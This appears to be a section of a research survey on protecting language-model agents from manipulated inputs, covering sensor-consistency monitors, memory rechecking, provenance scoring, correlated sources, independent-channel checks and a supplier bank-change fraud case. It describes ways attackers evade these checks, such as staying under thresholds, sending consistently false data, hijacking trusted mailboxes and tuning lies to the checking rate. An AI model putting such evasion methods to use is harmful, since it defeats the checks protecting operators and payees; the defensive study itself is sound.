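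An engine's remaining life never rises, and it falls by at most one cycle for each cycle the engine runs. If the estimate was 80 ten cycles ago, it should now be about 70, so an estimate of 110 or 20 is suspicious. The monitor takes several recent estimates, subtracts the cycles run since each one, and uses the median so that one bad estimate has little effect. If the new estimate is too far from the median, the monitor rejects it and passes the decision to a person.

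The monitor doesn't add rejected estimates to its history, so it may compare the next estimate with outdated values and reject that too. When the researchers set the rejection threshold from individual readings, aiming for 5% false alarms, they got 14% on one group of engines. They then calibrated it on the complete histories of unattacked engines, a method that requires at least 19 engines for a 5% target. Across 10,196 test readings, the false alarm rate was 2.7%.

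In the main test, the attacker knew the monitor's thresholds and tried to stay below them. The monitor still reduced how often the attacker could make a healthy engine seem to need urgent work, from 52.9% of readings to 4.6%. It also reduced how often the attacker could hide a failing engine's problem, from 15.1% of readings to zero. A conventional anomaly detector failed on 50.4% of readings when the attacker adapted to it. In a complete agent built on Qwen3-14B, a single all-purpose change to the sensor readings still succeeded 12% of the time with the monitor, compared with 54% with only a protective prompt.

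This test can't detect false data that stays consistent over time. An attacker who had controlled the sensors since the engine's first day could send plausible readings for an engine ageing at the normal rate, and each estimate would agree with the last. The undetectable attacks on learned policies used the same principle. An attacker can also trigger the alarm deliberately. Each alarm passes work to a person, so an attacker who can't change the agent's decisions may still be able to stop the agent from working.

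Agents that read text can rely on few rules as firm as those that describe how an engine ages. Suppose a company's payment agent receives an email saying that a supplier's bank account has changed. Suppliers sometimes change banks, so a surprise test can flag the email as unusual but can't tell whether the change is genuine or fraudulent.

### Repeating an action to test a memory

An agent that gets a surprising result can try the action again. Yin and Du (2026), in *GLOVE*, developed a procedure for agents whose memories go out of date:

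1. The agent stores each action with the situation in which it took it and the result.
2. When it takes the same action in the same situation, it compares the new result with the stored ones. The result counts as surprising if it was rare or absent before.
3. After one or more surprises in a row, the agent repeats the action a set number of times.
4. It deletes the old records of that action and stores the new results.

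The number of repeats, α, depends on how predictable the environment is. Yin and Du show that this many are enough:

α ≥ 2(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

K is the number of possible results, ε is the total error allowed in their estimated probabilities, and δ is the accepted chance of exceeding that error. With two possible results, an allowed total error of 0.2 and a 5% chance of exceeding it, the agent needs 220 repeats. In a deterministic environment, where an action always has the same result, one repeat is enough.

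One test used FrozenLake, a game in which the agent crosses a grid of ice without falling into holes. When the researchers changed the layout, the success rate of a GPT-4o agent with an ordinary memory fell from 85% to zero. With GLOVE, it fell from 80% to 75%. A real wheeled robot also recovered after the researchers replaced the coloured block it was looking for with another.

An agent that trusts only its latest result can keep avoiding an action after it becomes safe. In another FrozenLake test, an agent learned that moving down from one square led into a hole, so it stopped moving down. When the researchers made that move safe again, the agent didn't try it once in 381 moves. An attacker could exploit this by convincing a robot that the main road is permanently blocked, because the robot would never drive there and find it open. GLOVE instead rechecked the suspect record. It spent 30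 of the 310 moves available after the changes on checking, but still completed the task 31 times, compared with 18 for the best of six simpler rules.

In all these tests the environment changed, but nobody gave the agent false information about it. The theorem assumes that each repeat is a fair sample of how the environment behaves, which fails if an attacker supplies the result. A robot that repeats its query to a traffic service the attacker controls gets the same false answer, and one repeat is enough to learn that answer perfectly. Following GLOVE's procedure, the robot would then delete its accurate records and store the false one. Driving to the main road and looking would be a useful probe, because the attacker doesn't control what the robot sees there.

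Some actions can't be repeated as a check, since an agent can't pay an invoice twice to see whether the money arrives in the right place. For such cases, GLOVE has a slower mode that stops using the contradicted record and waits for evidence from later events. In FrozenLake, agents in this mode recovered from two changes by episodes 32 and 54, compared with 26 and 45 when they could repeat the action. Waiting suits an agent that makes the same kind of decision many times, but it wouldn't help with a single large payment because the evidence would arrive after the money had gone.

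### Scoring where information came from

Provenance scoring gives more weight to information from better sources. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of trust and authorisation in language-model agents, rank the user and the system's own instructions highest, internal documents above the open internet, and unverified third parties lowest. They then calculate:

trust in a belief = provenance × confidence × consistency

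Confidence is how sure the model is, and consistency is whether it reaches the same belief when it reasons about the question several times. The agent multiplies the result by its trust in the tools it plans to use and divides by the risk of the action, which is higher for actions that expose secrets, are hard to undo or affect many systems. If the ratio is high, the agent acts. If it is moderate, the agent asks the user, and if it is low, the system blocks the action.

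Suppose an attacker has taken over the supplier's real mailbox and sends the email about the new bank account from it. The address is familiar, so provenance might score 0.9. The message is clear, so confidence might be 0.95 and consistency 1. Trust in the belief is then 0.86, although the belief is false. Two of the three factors, confidence and consistency, measure the model's reasoning rather than the world, so a clear but false message can score higher than a confusing but true one. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (Abichandani, Chong and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent can fail as consistently as it succeeds.

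Shi and colleagues chose the scores in their worked cases themselves, so the cases illustrate the formula but don't test it. In one case, an action with a risk of 0.9 requires a ratio of trust to risk of at least 1.2. Trust scores can't exceed 1, so the highest possible ratio is 1 / 0.9, or 1.11, and the action could never go ahead automatically. Always requiring a person's approval for such an action may be sensible, but then the trust scores have no effect on whether the agent can act alone.

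Provenance scoring fails when an attacker forges a label or takes over a trusted source. *The Same Zero* (2026) classifies citation checks and statistical detectors as effective on familiar data but unreliable against forged metadata and poisoned data.

### Three sources and one feed

Agents often treat agreement between sources as confirmation, but matching reports look the same to an agent whether the sources are independent or all copy one feed. Suppose three traffic services each give a wrong report 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong with probability 0.05³, or once in 8,000 cases. If they all copy one feed, all three are wrong whenever the feed is, or once in 20 cases.

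The robot starts with a probability of 0.1 that the road is blocked. Three independent reports of a blockage would raise this to 0.999, but three copies of one report should raise it only to 0.68, the same as a single report.

Even a small chance that the three services share a feed removes most of the benefit of comparing them. If that chance is 10%, all three are wrong about once in 196 cases. Finding out whether the services are connected helps more than making each one more accurate. These rates cover only accidental errors, and an attacker who takes control of a shared feed can make all three services wrong whenever they choose.

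Li and colleagues' system traces each source to its origin and counts sources that share an origin as one. In a four-round test, scripted attackers repeated claims, presented one source as several, or slowly changed what a trusted source said. The table shows how many of 240 harmful updates to the agent's beliefs each defence let through, and how many of 219 legitimate updates it blocked.

| Defence | Harmful updates accepted | Legitimate updates blocked |
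|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 0 |
| List of verified sources | 24 | 0 |
| Classifier trained on provenance | 20 | 10 |
| Li and colleagues' system without the checks for shared origins and accumulated change | 74 | 0 |
| Full system | 0 | 0 |

With the two important checks removed, the system's other checks achieved nothing in this test. The researchers removed both at once, so the test doesn't show how much each contributed. All 20 of the classifier's failures involved the trusted source that changed its claims gradually, as a hijacked mailbox could.

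The perfect score warrants caution because the attacks target the weaknesses that the two checks were designed to cover. The system also depends on a registry that correctly records where each source gets its information. Li and colleagues leave tests of forged provenance and corrupted registries to future work.

### Checking through an independent channel

An independent channel supplies the same fact by a route the attacker doesn't control. The redundancy theorems from control engineering give the number of such routes a system needs, but they assume that checking takes no time or money. Most agents spend time or money on each check, so they have to choose what to check.

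*Lie Rarely, Lie Big* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) analyses this choice for a team of robots that measures every cell of a grid and shares the results. One robot is compromised and reports false values. The others can measure a cell again, but doing so uses part of the budget for surveying new cells. The attacker knows the detectors and tries to do as much damage as possible for a given number of extra alarms.

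When checks are scarce, the attacker does best by telling a few very large lies. In the researchers' setup, values range up to 25 times the typical measurement noise, and the alarm sounds if two measurements of a cell differ by more than 2.77 times the noise. A check almost always exposes a lie of the maximum size, but if the others check only 10% of cells, most such lies go undetected. At that rate, counting only this alarm, a maximum lie causes about four times as much error per expected extra alarm as a lie the size of the noise. If the others check 95% of cells, the small lie causes nearly twice as much error per expected extra alarm as the large one. More checking therefore pushes the attacker towards lies that do less harm, though it doesn't end the attack.

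A check is weaker if the attacker sees the honest answer first. If a compromised robot measures a cell after an honest robot has, it can always avoid an alarm by reporting a value just close enough to the honest one. This can still shift the average of the two measurements by about 0.85 times the noise. That error is small on a map, but when the fact is an exact string, such as an account number, an attacker who sees the expected answer can pass the check by repeating it.

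Anand and Pappas also ran the survey with language models controlling the honest robots. The models showed no bias in which reports they rechecked, but they rechecked at an unpredictable rate. A developer who needs a particular rate should therefore enforce it in software.

An attacker defeats an independent channel by taking control of it too, or by getting the agent to use a channel that only looks independent. Once the attacker controls every available channel, the agent is back in the situation that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's proof describes.

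### A payment to a changed bank account

Suppose the payment agent has a $20,000 invoice from the supplier that just announced a new bank account. None of the studies in this section tested this case, but their results suggest a procedure.

1. **List the premises.** The payment depends on the beliefs that the goods arrived, the invoice is genuine, the amount is right, nobody has paid it already, and the new account belongs to the supplier. A written belief record makes this list easier to produce, and software can require one before every large payment.

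2. **Find the premises that would reverse the decision.** The agent takes each premise in turn and asks what it would do if that premise were false. If the goods had arrived on Tuesday instead of Monday, it would still pay. If the account belonged to someone else, it would not, and it might never recover the money. The account therefore needs the most careful check, even if the agent feels sure about it.

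3. **Check those premises through a separate channel.** Someone calls the supplier on a number from the original contract, not from the email. If the number comes from the agent's memory or a supplier database, the caller first confirms that nobody has changed it recently. The caller asks the supplier to read out the new account number and doesn't read it out for confirmation, so that an impostor can't just agree. If nobody answers, the agent holds the payment.

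4. **Recheck just before paying.** A later email could change the stored account between Tuesday's call and Friday's payment. Software compares the account in the final payment order with the one the supplier read out, and blocks the payment if they differ.

The other methods are weaker here. A surprise test can usefully trigger the procedure, since a changed account is unusual, but it can't show whether the change is genuine. Replying to the email only means asking the attacker again. A one-cent trial payment has the same flaw, because an attacker who controls both the account and the mailbox can confirm that the cent arrived. The email would pass provenance scoring because it came from the supplier's real address.

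If the call costs $10 of someone's time and reliably exposes a fraud, it is worth making if more than one such request in 2,000 is fraudulent. Real checks also raise false alarms, for example when a supplier's new employee doesn't know the account number. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 requests are fraudulent, and the check stops 95% of those but also 3% of the genuine ones. It would stop 9 or 10 fraudulent requests and about 30 genuine ones, so about three-quarters of its alarms would be false.

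That can still be worthwhile, because a delayed payment does far less harm than a stolen one. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) recommends the same approach for checking agents' actions in general. It checks actions before they run and accepts some unnecessary refusals, which people can correct later, to prevent errors that nobody would notice. The developer sets a minimum level of safety, then chooses the threshold that meets it while letting through the most correct actions.

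The procedure requires the attacker to control the telephone line as well as the mailbox. It doesn't protect against a dishonest employee at the supplier who answers the call and reads out the number of a private account. The final check would then pass, because the account in the payment order would match the one the employee gave.
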